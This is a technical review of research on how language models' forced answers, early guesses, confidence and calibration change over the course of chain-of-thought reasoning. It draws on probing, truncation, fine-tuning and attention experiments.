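If forced answers improve as a model reasons, the improvement may come from the content of the reasoning, from the extra length, or from having any text that looks like reasoning. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations on three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models. They forced an answer after each tenth of the reasoning, then repeated the test after replacing the reasoning with other text of the same length.

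On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 31% to 42% with no reasoning and 49% to 73% with the full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the ranges were 40% to 50% and 61% to 79%. The table shows how full-length text of each kind changed accuracy across the models and both benchmarks.

| Text before the forced answer | Change from no reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning on the question | +18.1 to +33.1 |
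| The same reasoning with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Reasoning on a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Length and style therefore explain very little of the improvement. Shuffled reasoning helped somewhat, perhaps because it still contained the solution's key terms and sometimes the answer itself. Most of the benefit required coherent reasoning about the question.

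The steepest gains came in the last 40% of the reasoning, which seems to conflict with the idea that models settle on an answer early. Some of this late rise may come from forced answers repeating conclusions the model has already written. Forced answers can also go wrong for trivial reasons. In 27% of its chains, Qwen3-8B wrote the formatting command that puts a box around a final answer. This made it more likely to give "A" when forced to answer, so its measured accuracy dropped at the very end of the reasoning.

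Reasoning also made some answers worse. Ballon and colleagues compared the forced answers at the start and end of the chain, and found that answers changed from right to wrong on 7% to 11% of GPQA questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions. More changed from wrong to right, so average accuracy still rose.

In another test, a second model received part of the reasoning of a different, usually weaker, model. The test used questions where that reasoning had led to a wrong forced answer. Given the first fifth of the reasoning on GPQA, the second model was right 21% to 34% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 43% to 68% of the time if it could continue reasoning. Given four-fifths, it was right 16% to 25% of the time if it had to answer at once, and 26% to 50% if it could continue. So a model can recover from a bad start, but recovery becomes less likely as the flawed text gets longer.

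### Cutting the reasoning short

Other studies have measured how accuracy changes when the end of the reasoning is removed. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), over 90% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when only the first three-quarters of the reasoning was kept, and about three-quarters stayed correct with only the first half. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divided chains of thought at tokens where the model was especially uncertain about what to write next. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 92.6%, while removing 67.4% of tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points.

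These cuts follow a fixed rule. If a probe decides when to stop instead, as in Goodfire's experiments, the savings depend on the confidence threshold. A 95% threshold saved R1 68% of tokens on MMLU, and an 80% threshold saved 50% on GPQA. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy. The paper's summary gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA without naming a threshold, so those figures are hard to compare with the others.

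In these tests, the answer at the stopping point was the probe's prediction. The tests therefore show that the hidden states contained enough information to identify a good answer, but not that R1 would have written the same answer if the researchers had interrupted it there.

### Confidence rises on wrong answers too

*Think or Not?* found that models started with lower entropy, meaning less uncertainty, on questions they went on to get right. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose during reasoning for both right and wrong answers, so a model may end up confident in a wrong answer. The difference in confidence between the two stayed about the same on GPQA and shrank for most models on MMLU-Pro.

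How uncertainty changes during reasoning may be more informative than its final level. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty in five language models as they worked on grade-school mathematics and ProntoQA logic puzzles. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in chains that ended with a correct answer than in those that ended with a wrong one. A classifier using these patterns predicted correctness with an AUC of up to 0.807, and reached 0.801 using only the first few hundred tokens.

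Entropy curves also don't show which answer is in the lead, so they can hide the reversal of an early preference. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, then 0.5 each, then 0.2 and 0.8. Its entropy goes from 0.72 bits to 1 and back to 0.72. The entropy would have been the same at every point if the first answer had regained its lead, returning the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2.

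*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) found that chains with similar entropy curves often differed in which answers had been most probable along the way. The study covered 16 models, few of them trained for long reasoning. Researchers therefore need to track the answers as well as the entropy to find out whether an early preference survives.

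### Recall questions and multi-step questions

Early preferences last longest on questions that a model can answer mainly from memory. Probes could identify R1's final answer on MMLU almost immediately, whereas on GPQA the answer became clearer as the chain of thought progressed. Qwen3-4B likewise kept its first answer on most multiple-choice questions but changed it on most mathematics problems. This is probably because a model can retrieve a fact while reading the question, but a long calculation needs intermediate results that the model may have to write down to work out.

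These comparisons don't fully separate the number of steps from difficulty, because GPQA questions require both more steps and rarer knowledge than MMLU questions. A better test would include obscure facts, which are hard but need only one step, and long chains of easy sums. Xu and colleagues' probes did poorly at first on simple but lengthy tasks such as counting digits, which suggests that the number of steps matters apart from difficulty.

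Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, argue that how an answer emerges depends more on the model than on the task. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence the most. In GPT-OSS-20B, this rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to emerge suddenly. The largest rise came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning, depending on the benchmark, but after only 13% to 23% in Google's Gemma 4 26B.

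This result conflicts less with the Goodfire findings than it seems to. Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning added little confidence. That removes most of the questions on which an early preference would have lasted from start to finish. On the remaining questions, when the answer emerges may well depend more on the model than on the benchmark. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA is instead about how often the model needs to reason.

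### Why later text can matter when the answer is stable

Reasoning that comes after the forced answer has stopped changing may still matter, because a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model works out that a sum is 408, then adds the numbers again in a different order and gets 408 again. The forced answer is the same before and after, but if the first calculation had been wrong, the second could have corrected it. Stable answers come disproportionately from cases where there was no mistake to correct, so they can't show what the check would have done when there was one.

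A check that never changes the model's favoured answer can still change its confidence in that answer. For example, confidence in option B could rise from 0.55 to 0.95 while the forced answer stays at B. The difference matters if the model samples its answer, or if someone uses the model's confidence to decide whether to trust the answer.

A forced answer can also differ from the answer the model would likely reach if it kept reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues let the model continue from each point 16 times and recorded the final answers. On a long multiplication, a model might guess wrongly whenever researchers interrupted it, yet reach the right product in all 16 continuations. Its final answer would be predictable from the start, even though the model would need the written working to reach it.

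Scalena and colleagues tested directly whether later text can affect a settled answer. They took GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on problems from the 2025 AIME and altered some of the numbers that came after the answer had emerged. The final answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of these numbers, but in only 72% when they changed half. The model was evidently still using the later text, at least when that text contained many errors.

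The reasoning up to the point where the answer emerged mattered more. When the researchers kept only that text and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed half the numbers, it stayed the same in 27%. Scalena and colleagues therefore say the later reasoning has little influence on the answer, but they warn against concluding that it is useless. It could still affect the model's confidence or help it with a follow-up question.

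Text that a model has rejected can also influence its later reasoning. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took chains of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B had answered competition mathematics problems incorrectly, and studied the attempts the models had abandoned along the way. When R1 continued from just after its last failed attempt, it reached the right answer 9.7% of the time. When the researchers deleted that attempt and let R1 continue from the text before it, the rate rose to 23.8%. They didn't test the effect of deleting other passages of the same length, so failed attempts may not be uniquely harmful.

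## Changing the first guess by experiment

An early preference that matches the final answer may have had no effect on it. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, studied cases where the two differ. They proposed that a wrong first guess makes a model keep checking an answer it has already worked out. To test this, they tried to change the guess or block the model's access to it, and measured the effect on the reasoning.

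### How far the guess is from the answer

Dang and colleagues call the early preference an "internal bias" and measured it with forced answers. They used four prompts that end the reasoning immediately and sampled 16 answers with each, for 64 forced answers per question. The model also answered each question once with full reasoning.

For numerical questions, the measure was the average distance between the forced answers and the reasoned one. If reasoning gives 3, and the 64 forced answers are 48 twos and 16 threes, the average distance is 48/64 = 0.75. For multiple-choice questions, the measure was the share of forced answers that differed from the reasoned one. Both measures compare the model's answers with each other, so they don't depend on the answer key.

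One task, CharCount, asks how often a letter occurs in a word. Every word has at least three copies of the letter and at least one double letter, which can be hard to count because a model may read the pair as a single token. KnowLogic consists of logic questions in Chinese that can have more than one correct option. The researchers also used AIME problems. They split each set of questions in half by how far the first guess was from the reasoned answer, then compared the length of the reasoning in the two halves.

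| Task and model | Accuracy of forced answers | Accuracy after reasoning | Extra length when the guess was further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount (Chinese), DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 32.1% |
| CharCount (Chinese), QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 21.0% |
| CharCount (Chinese), R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 30.1% |
| KnowLogic, DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4% | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| KnowLogic, QwQ-32B | 29.7% | 51.6% | 25.9% |
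| KnowLogic, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.9% | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3% | 76.7% | 23.6% |
| AIME 2024, QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 73.3% | 32.1% |
| AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.0% | 63.3% | 43.1% |

On the 30 AIME problems, the most common forced answer was right once for DeepSeek-R1 and never for QwQ-32B. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 solved 23 and QwQ-32B solved 22. On problems this hard, the first guess is nearly always wrong, and the models usually change it when they reason.

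Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half where the guess was further off, and 15% to 21% longer with the English version of CharCount. The AIME comparisons are weak evidence, because each half contains only 15 problems and the lengths vary by thousands of tokens. The gap of 1,829 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 could easily be due to chance. The distance measure also depends on the size of the answer. A guess of 20 is off by 10 if the answer is 30 and by 880 if it is 900, so the half with larger distances will mostly contain problems with large answers.

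Bad guesses and long reasoning might occur together because hard questions cause both. Dang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the text before the first written answer was about equally long whether the guess was close or far off, so most of the extra length came afterwards. But an answer that a model reaches quickly may still need checking. For example, a word with an unusual spelling might lead to both a poor guess and an unreliable count.

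### Counting the Rs in "strawberry"

Dang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 how many Rs are in "strawberry". Its first guess was two. In its reasoning, the model spelled the word correctly, found an R in the third, eighth and ninth positions, and counted three. It then wrote "But I thought strawberry has two Rs" and started again.

The model reached the answer "three" more than ten times and gave it as its final answer. Along the way, its reasoning text questioned the spelling, discussed the pronunciation and described a dictionary lookup that it did not perform. At one point it wrote that three "contradicts my initial thought".

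The guess's effect is unusually easy to see in this example because the model wrote the guess down and gave it as a reason for counting again. Another example is an AIME problem that asks for the smallest number base in which more than ten numbers have a certain property. The answer is 211, but DeepSeek-R1's forced answers ranged from 15 to 25. After finding 211, the model tested bases 31, 61, 106 and 121 and found only seven such numbers in each. Dang and colleagues attribute these checks to the low guess, but the problem asks for the smallest base, so testing smaller ones is sensible whatever the first guess was.

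The distilled model sometimes never finished checking and repeated the same text until it reached its token limit. On CharCount, this happened in 6.6% of cases where its guess was far from the last number it had written, and in 2.8% of cases where the two were close.

### Removing the question

A model can return to the question at any point in its reasoning, and each time it may form the same guess again. To prevent this, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt once the distilled 14-billion-parameter model had written an answer, and let it continue from its reasoning alone. They measured the effect as

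r = (L_original − L_removed) / (L_original − P_first)

where L is the length of the response and P_first is the position of the first answer. On AIME 2024, the average response fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, and the first answer came after 5,023. The model therefore wrote 3,090 fewer tokens out of the 5,773 that normally followed the first answer, which gives r = 53.5%.

| Task | Average length, before and after removal | Cut in the text after the first answer | Accuracy, before and after removal |
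|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount (English) | 541 → 453 | 31.1% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| CharCount (Chinese) | 1,082 → 783 | 35.8% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| KnowLogic | 6,321 → 5,858 | 33.1% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,796 → 7,706 | 53.5% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,429 → 10,303 | 34.3% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

The savings range from 7% of the whole response on KnowLogic to 29% on AIME 2024. The accuracy gains amount to one more problem solved on AIME 2024 and three more on AIME 2025. Dang and colleagues attribute the gains on the harder tasks largely to runs that had previously got stuck repeating themselves.

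The stable accuracy is partly a result of the design. The researchers chose where to delete the question by letting the model finish, then finding the earliest passage that contained its final answer. If the model wrote a wrong answer first and later corrected it, they deleted the question only after the correction. The experiment therefore hardly tests whether a model can still correct a wrong first answer without the question.

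Deleting the question also removes information the model needs to check its work. The model can still repeat its arithmetic, but it can't check whether it misread a condition unless its reasoning restates that condition. Losing the source of a misleading guess and losing the means of checking an answer would both shorten the text, so the shorter length alone doesn't show which was the cause.

The results for the two halves of the Chinese CharCount questions help to separate these explanations. Removal shortened the reasoning by 207 tokens in the half where the guess was closer and by 391 in the half where it was further off. If only a conflict with the guess mattered, removal should have had little effect where the guess was close. Assuming that the first answer came after about 245 tokens in both halves, removal cut the text after it by about 30% in the closer half and 40% in the other.

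Much of the effect may therefore be unrelated to a conflict, although the half with closer guesses still contained many wrong ones. The rest of the effect fits the hypothesis. Removal reduced the difference in length between the halves from 31.5% to 15.2% on CharCount, and from 43.1% to 12.5% on AIME 2024. Perfect separation may be impossible with this method, because the model uses the same text to form its guess and to check its answer.

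Most of the lost checks would probably have changed nothing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, located every candidate answer, right or wrong, in the reasoning of eight models on mathematics problems. Over 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate still raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, but it took up 17% to 48% of the tokens.

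Dang and colleagues also tried four existing ways of shortening the reasoning, including fine-tuning on shorter examples and stopping when a probe was confident. All four shortened it on CharCount, but none removed its link to the first guess. The difference between the halves was still between 27% and 46%, compared with 31.5% originally.

### Teaching the model true and false counts

In another experiment, Dang and colleagues left the question in place and tried to change the model's first guess by fine-tuning. Unlike steering, fine-tuning alters the model before it reads the question. They trained the distilled model on plain statements such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", with 50 rewordings for each word. The statements contained no reasoning, so the training gave the model no examples of shorter or longer chains of thought.

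The researchers trained the model on false counts for the 500 words on which the guess had been closest to the reasoned answer. They also trained the model on true counts for the 500 words on which the guess had been furthest from it. In each case, a control model learned statements of the same kind about other words, to allow for the effects of the training itself.

| Words tested | Training statements | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
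|---|---|---|---|
| Guess originally close | False, about other words (control) | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Guess originally close | False, about these words | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Guess originally far off | True, about other words (control) | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Guess originally far off | True, about these words | 412.1 | 76.6% |

False statements about the tested words made the reasoning 28% longer than in the control, and true ones made it 31% shorter. Both differences are more than four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They are the study's best evidence that wrong guesses cause longer reasoning, because the model could still read the question and check its work.

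After learning false counts for those words, the model still answered 83.4% of the questions correctly. It usually overrode the false counts, but took longer to finish. Accuracy was 6.1 percentage points lower than in the control, so the training apparently changed some final answers too.

The result suggests that knowledge stored in the model is one source of first guesses, but it doesn't show that the effect begins at step zero. A fact learned in training is available throughout the reasoning, so the model might recall a false count only after it has begun spelling the word. Dang and colleagues report the length and accuracy of the responses after fine-tuning, but they don't report new forced answers, which would have shown how much the first guess had changed.

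### Finding the guess in the hidden states

To check that their forced answers weren't just a product of the unusual prompt, Dang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the most common forced answer from the distilled model's hidden states. They averaged the states at layer 24 of 48 over the question's tokens and trained the network on 2,000 CharCount words. On 200 new words, it predicted the most common forced answer up to 85% of the time.

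The forced answer was wrong for half of the test words, so a probe that had only learned to count letters perfectly would have matched about 50% of the forced answers. The model's guess, including its mistakes, was evidently readable from the question alone. A similar probe reached 72% just before words such as "wait", where the model was about to reconsider. This result is weaker evidence of a hidden preference, because the guess may already have appeared in the text by then, as it did with "strawberry".

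The researchers also used a lens to look for number words that the model was internally close to writing but didn't write. They grouped the CharCount words by their most common forced answer, from one to five, and found that the matching number appeared more often than average in every group. Where the guess was four, this could reflect a correct count. But every CharCount word has at least three copies of the letter, so one and two could not have been correct counts.

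### Returning to the question

A language model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which assigns each token a weight. Dang and colleagues compared these weights with what each token would get if the model spread its attention evenly. In layers 21 to 30 of the distilled model, attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to reconsider its answer. Attention to earlier counts also rose.

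In a "strawberry" example, the model attended more to the question and its own restatement of it, and less to the passage where it had counted the letters, when it wrote "Wait" than when it wrote "three". Dang and colleagues suggest that attending to the question again brings back the first guess. But a model would also need to attend to the question to check its answer, so the attention pattern has the same ambiguity as the removal experiment. The increase was also specific to certain layers, and attention to the question was not notably high at these points in the other groups of layers they examined.

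They then made the model stop and answer whenever attention to the question was unusually high at the end of a sentence. On Chinese CharCount, this roughly halved the length of the reasoning and reduced the difference between the halves to 9.4%, while accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Attention is therefore a useful signal for when to stop on this task. The result doesn't show that the guess caused the extra text, because the method cuts off any kind of checking.

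### Damaging the reasoning instead

Dang and colleagues changed the question or the model and left the written reasoning alone. An older kind of experiment changes the written reasoning instead. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, or put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, they took this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Their main model had 175 billion parameters and predated reasoning models, and its chains averaged only four sentences.

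The results depended heavily on the task. The chain of thought changed the answer on more than 60% of a set of algebra problems, but on less than 10% of some school science questions. On most tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may be able to predict the answer confidently without reasoning first.

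An unchanged answer is harder to interpret in a reasoning model, because the model may have corrected the mistake. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine such models on problems that all of them could solve. They interrupted each model's own reasoning with insertions such as a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then sampled eight continuations. In most settings, the majority of the eight still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, each followed by some of the model's own reasoning.

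Recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth. The models also expressed more doubt than usual after an interruption. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, expressions of doubt became rarer and accuracy fell. Paraphrasing had barely affected accuracy in the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested.

Models recover less well when the misleading text comes at the start of their reasoning. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that distilled DeepSeek models could usually recognise an irrelevant passage as unhelpful when asked about it. But when the same passage opened their own reasoning, they often continued from it, and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers inserted these passages, so the results don't show how well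 a model resists its own guess.

### A guess can lose and still have an effect

A first guess may keep affecting the reasoning long after it stops showing up in forced answers. Dang and colleagues took 100 words for which the distilled model most often answered two when forced to answer, but correctly answered three after reasoning. They forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning. On average, the preference for two disappeared after one sentence, in which the model spelled out the word. In a subset where the first guess was especially strong, the preference faded gradually.

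By this measure, the model usually drops the guess almost as soon as it starts reasoning. But the fine-tuning experiment suggests that wrong information about the answer also affects how long the model reasons. Counting how often forced answers change, as Datta and colleagues did, can therefore miss part of an early preference's influence, because it records which answer is ahead but not how much checking the model does before accepting it.

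A related effect appears when models write down their first estimate. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether models' own values influence their numerical estimates. Most models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the disfavoured side of a threshold. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine questions. The study suggests that an unwelcome first estimate may cause both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, in which case the correlation wouldn't show that reasoning removes bias.

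*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) set different limits on how long seven models could reason in tests of cognitive bias. No model became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. The length of a chain of thought therefore does not reliably show whether a model has moved away from its first impression. In the letter-counting experiments, chains tended to be longer when the first impression was further from the model's final answer.

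## Whether confidence before reasoning predicts success

A model can have almost no chance of answering correctly before it reasons and still be likely to succeed afterwards. In the AIME tests by Dang and colleagues, the answer QwQ-32B gave most often when forced to respond before reasoning was wrong on all 30 problems, but the model solved 22 of them after reasoning. Accurate confidence would therefore have been near zero for the first guesses but would have averaged about 73% for the answers after reasoning.

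### Confidence in an answer and expected success

Confidence in an answer is the probability that the answer a model would give now is right, while expected success is the probability that the model will be right after it has reasoned. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) separates them with two questions about the same internal state: whether an answer forced at that point would be correct, and how likely the model is to end with a correct answer if it continues. The probabilities and entropies researchers get from forced answers directly measure only confidence in the current answer.

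The practice of asking language models whether they know something goes back largely to the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They distinguished P(True), the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct, from P(IK), short for "I know", the probability that it will answer the question correctly, whichever answer it gives. The two can differ even on a question that needs no reasoning. If a model is asked for any composite (non-prime) whole number from 1 to 100 and picks from that range at random, its answers have an entropy of 6.64 bits, but it is right 74% of the time.

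Forecasts made before and after reasoning also have different targets. Suppose a model solves a problem in six of eight runs. Before it reasons, the best forecast is 0.75 for every run, because nothing yet distinguishes them. Afterwards, the forecast should be close to 1 for the six correct answers and close to 0 for the two wrong ones. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give both forecasts and scored each against its own target. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that gave only one forecast.

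### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, n is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

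Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 15 of 50 hard ones. If its confidence is 0.99 on every easy question and 0.95 on every hard one, its ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.30 − 0.95| = 0.37. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same answers. The last column gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

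| Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a very overconfident model can have the same AUC as a perfectly calibrated one. Conversely, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

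Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's confidence can rank questions well but be poorly calibrated. They fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia questions to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, then tested it on arithmetic. Its AUC was higher on arithmetic than on trivia (0.928 against 0.864), but its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). When the training included arithmetic, the Brier score fell to 0.042. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so P(IK) predicted whether it would succeed after reasoning. The AUC there was 0.624 after training on trivia alone and 0.752 after training on trivia and three other tasks.

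Some error is unavoidable when forecasting success before reasoning, because outcomes can vary between runs. If a model solves a problem in 75% of its runs, even the ideal forecast of 0.75 has an expected Brier score of 0.19.

### Confidence stated in words

The easiest way to get a model's forecast of its own success is to ask for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives models a problem and asks for their chance of solving it, but tells them not to solve it. Reasoning models may try to solve it anyway, and the figure they give then doesn't measure confidence before reasoning. To find such cases, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) looks for features like numbered steps and mathematical notation.

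In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the reasoning budget to zero and asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

In a second experiment, models could accept or decline contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, on tasks where they succeeded half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts. Its profits rose, even though it did not get better at ranking the tasks.

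Newer models also rank their chances of success only moderately well. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before they solved each problem. The average AUC was 0.61 on factual and mathematical questions and 0.73 on logic questions. For five open models, it was between 0.56 and 0.61. Linear probes on the open models' hidden states at the end of the same confidence request had AUCs 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the models' stated confidence. The hidden states therefore contained information about success that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

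Podolak and Verma (2025) report in *Read Your Own Mind* that reasoning makes stated confidence more informative. They gave the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 270 questions and asked for an answer to each, followed by a confidence from 0% to 100%. They made the model answer at once in some runs and reason for a set number of tokens in others, adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped early. For comparison, they sampled ten answers without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy across the groups. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether an answer was right.

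| Questions | Stated confidence, no reasoning | Stated confidence, about 200 tokens | Entropy over ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 270 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Fact retrieval | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

With much longer reasoning, the AUC of stated confidence over all questions rose to 0.88. On fact retrieval, the first 200 tokens raised accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so the model became much better at judging its answers without getting many more right. A second model that read only the chain of thought could reconstruct very similar confidence levels, which suggests that stated confidence largely reflects the alternatives that came up in the text.

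In Podolak and Verma's comparison, the ten sampled answers also came without reasoning, and their entropy predicted correctness well. The model's uncertainty was therefore already present in its probabilities at step zero, though the model couldn't put it into words. This makes doubtful their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report before it reasons. The columns also refer to different answers. The most common of the ten samples was right 37% of the time, while the answer after 200 tokens was right 55% of the time.

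### Entropy and agreement among samples

Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, and measuring entropy once may work as well on short factual questions. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of trivia-style questions. They measured entropy at the first meaningful token of the answer, skipping words such as "Answer:". The mean AUC was 0.82 for this entropy, 0.79 for agreement in meaning among sampled answers and 0.70 for stated confidence.

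Entropy predicted success better than agreement did, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons. Combining the two raised the AUC by only 0.021 on average, so they seem to measure much the same uncertainty.

These models answered directly, so the study measured their confidence in the current answer. To test whether confidence predicts success after reasoning, researchers must compare confidence before reasoning starts with the final result, as *Think or Not?* did with its entropy curves.

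*Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) found that entropy separated right answers from wrong ones in three models with strong reasoning training, but hardly at all in Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The paper averaged next-token entropy over a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens, rather than measuring it before reasoning starts, and a model may have done most of its reasoning by the end of that attempt.

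Cohen's d expresses each gap as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It was between 0.66 and 1.95 in the three reasoning-trained models and −0.19 in Llama, where the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Right answers had slightly lower entropy in Llama too (0.242 against 0.255), and its d is negative only because the averages were subtracted in the opposite order.

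The highest values come from AIME sets of 30 problems, while the Llama result comes from GPQA Diamond, where the other three models had d values of 0.72 to 0.82. If the entropies follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.55 for Llama.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. One instruction-tuned model is weak evidence for that, because Llama differs from the others in many ways besides its training method. Yang, Zhao and colleagues also found lower entropy for correct answers in Llama and Gemma models, though they measured it while the models were giving their answers.

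### Predicting success from the question alone

A probe can be trained to predict whether a model will succeed without first obtaining an answer. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (*Knowing Before Saying*, 2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two instruction-tuned models that wrote a short chain of thought when prompted. They selected mathematics problems so that each model was right on exactly half. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and tested it on about 1,000 problems per set. As a baseline, they trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone.

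| Model and problems | Probe accuracy | Text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. In most rows, the probe's success comes mainly from the wording of the problem, and the hidden states add 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. The smaller differences are close to the margin of error. Afzal and colleagues also seem to have chosen the best layer using the test problems, which favours the probe.

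Responses were also capped at 512 tokens. If the cap cut off some solutions before they reached an answer, the probe may have partly predicted which solutions would be long.

A language model that reads the reasoning text might predict success as well as a probe of hidden states does. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe of hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning, before any answer had appeared. The probe had an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for simple features of the text. But a fine-tuned language model that read the same text did about as well as the probe when the comparison was between questions.

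On olympiad problems, a probe could predict whether Llama would answer correctly before it was clear what the answer would be. The probe was 76.4% accurate before the first token and 75.9% accurate at the end of the chain of thought. But when the researchers interrupted the model halfway and asked for its answer, that answer matched the final one in only 28 of 100 cases.

Hidden states seem to contain information beyond the question's wording that helps a probe predict success on a new subject. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia and compared them with classifiers that used a numerical summary of the question's text. On new trivia questions, the text classifiers did better for five of six models. On questions about which country a city is in, the probes did better, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66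 to 0.71 for the text classifiers.

On GSM8K, the same probes were close to chance, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.60. The probes gave especially low scores to questions that a model answered with "I don't know", so they may detect how familiar a model is with a subject. That would help predict success on questions about cities but not on problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

Alternatively, a probe may detect only how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data. On trivia questions that only one model answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was about 0.06 higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. This difference is small, so most of the signal was probably common to both models.

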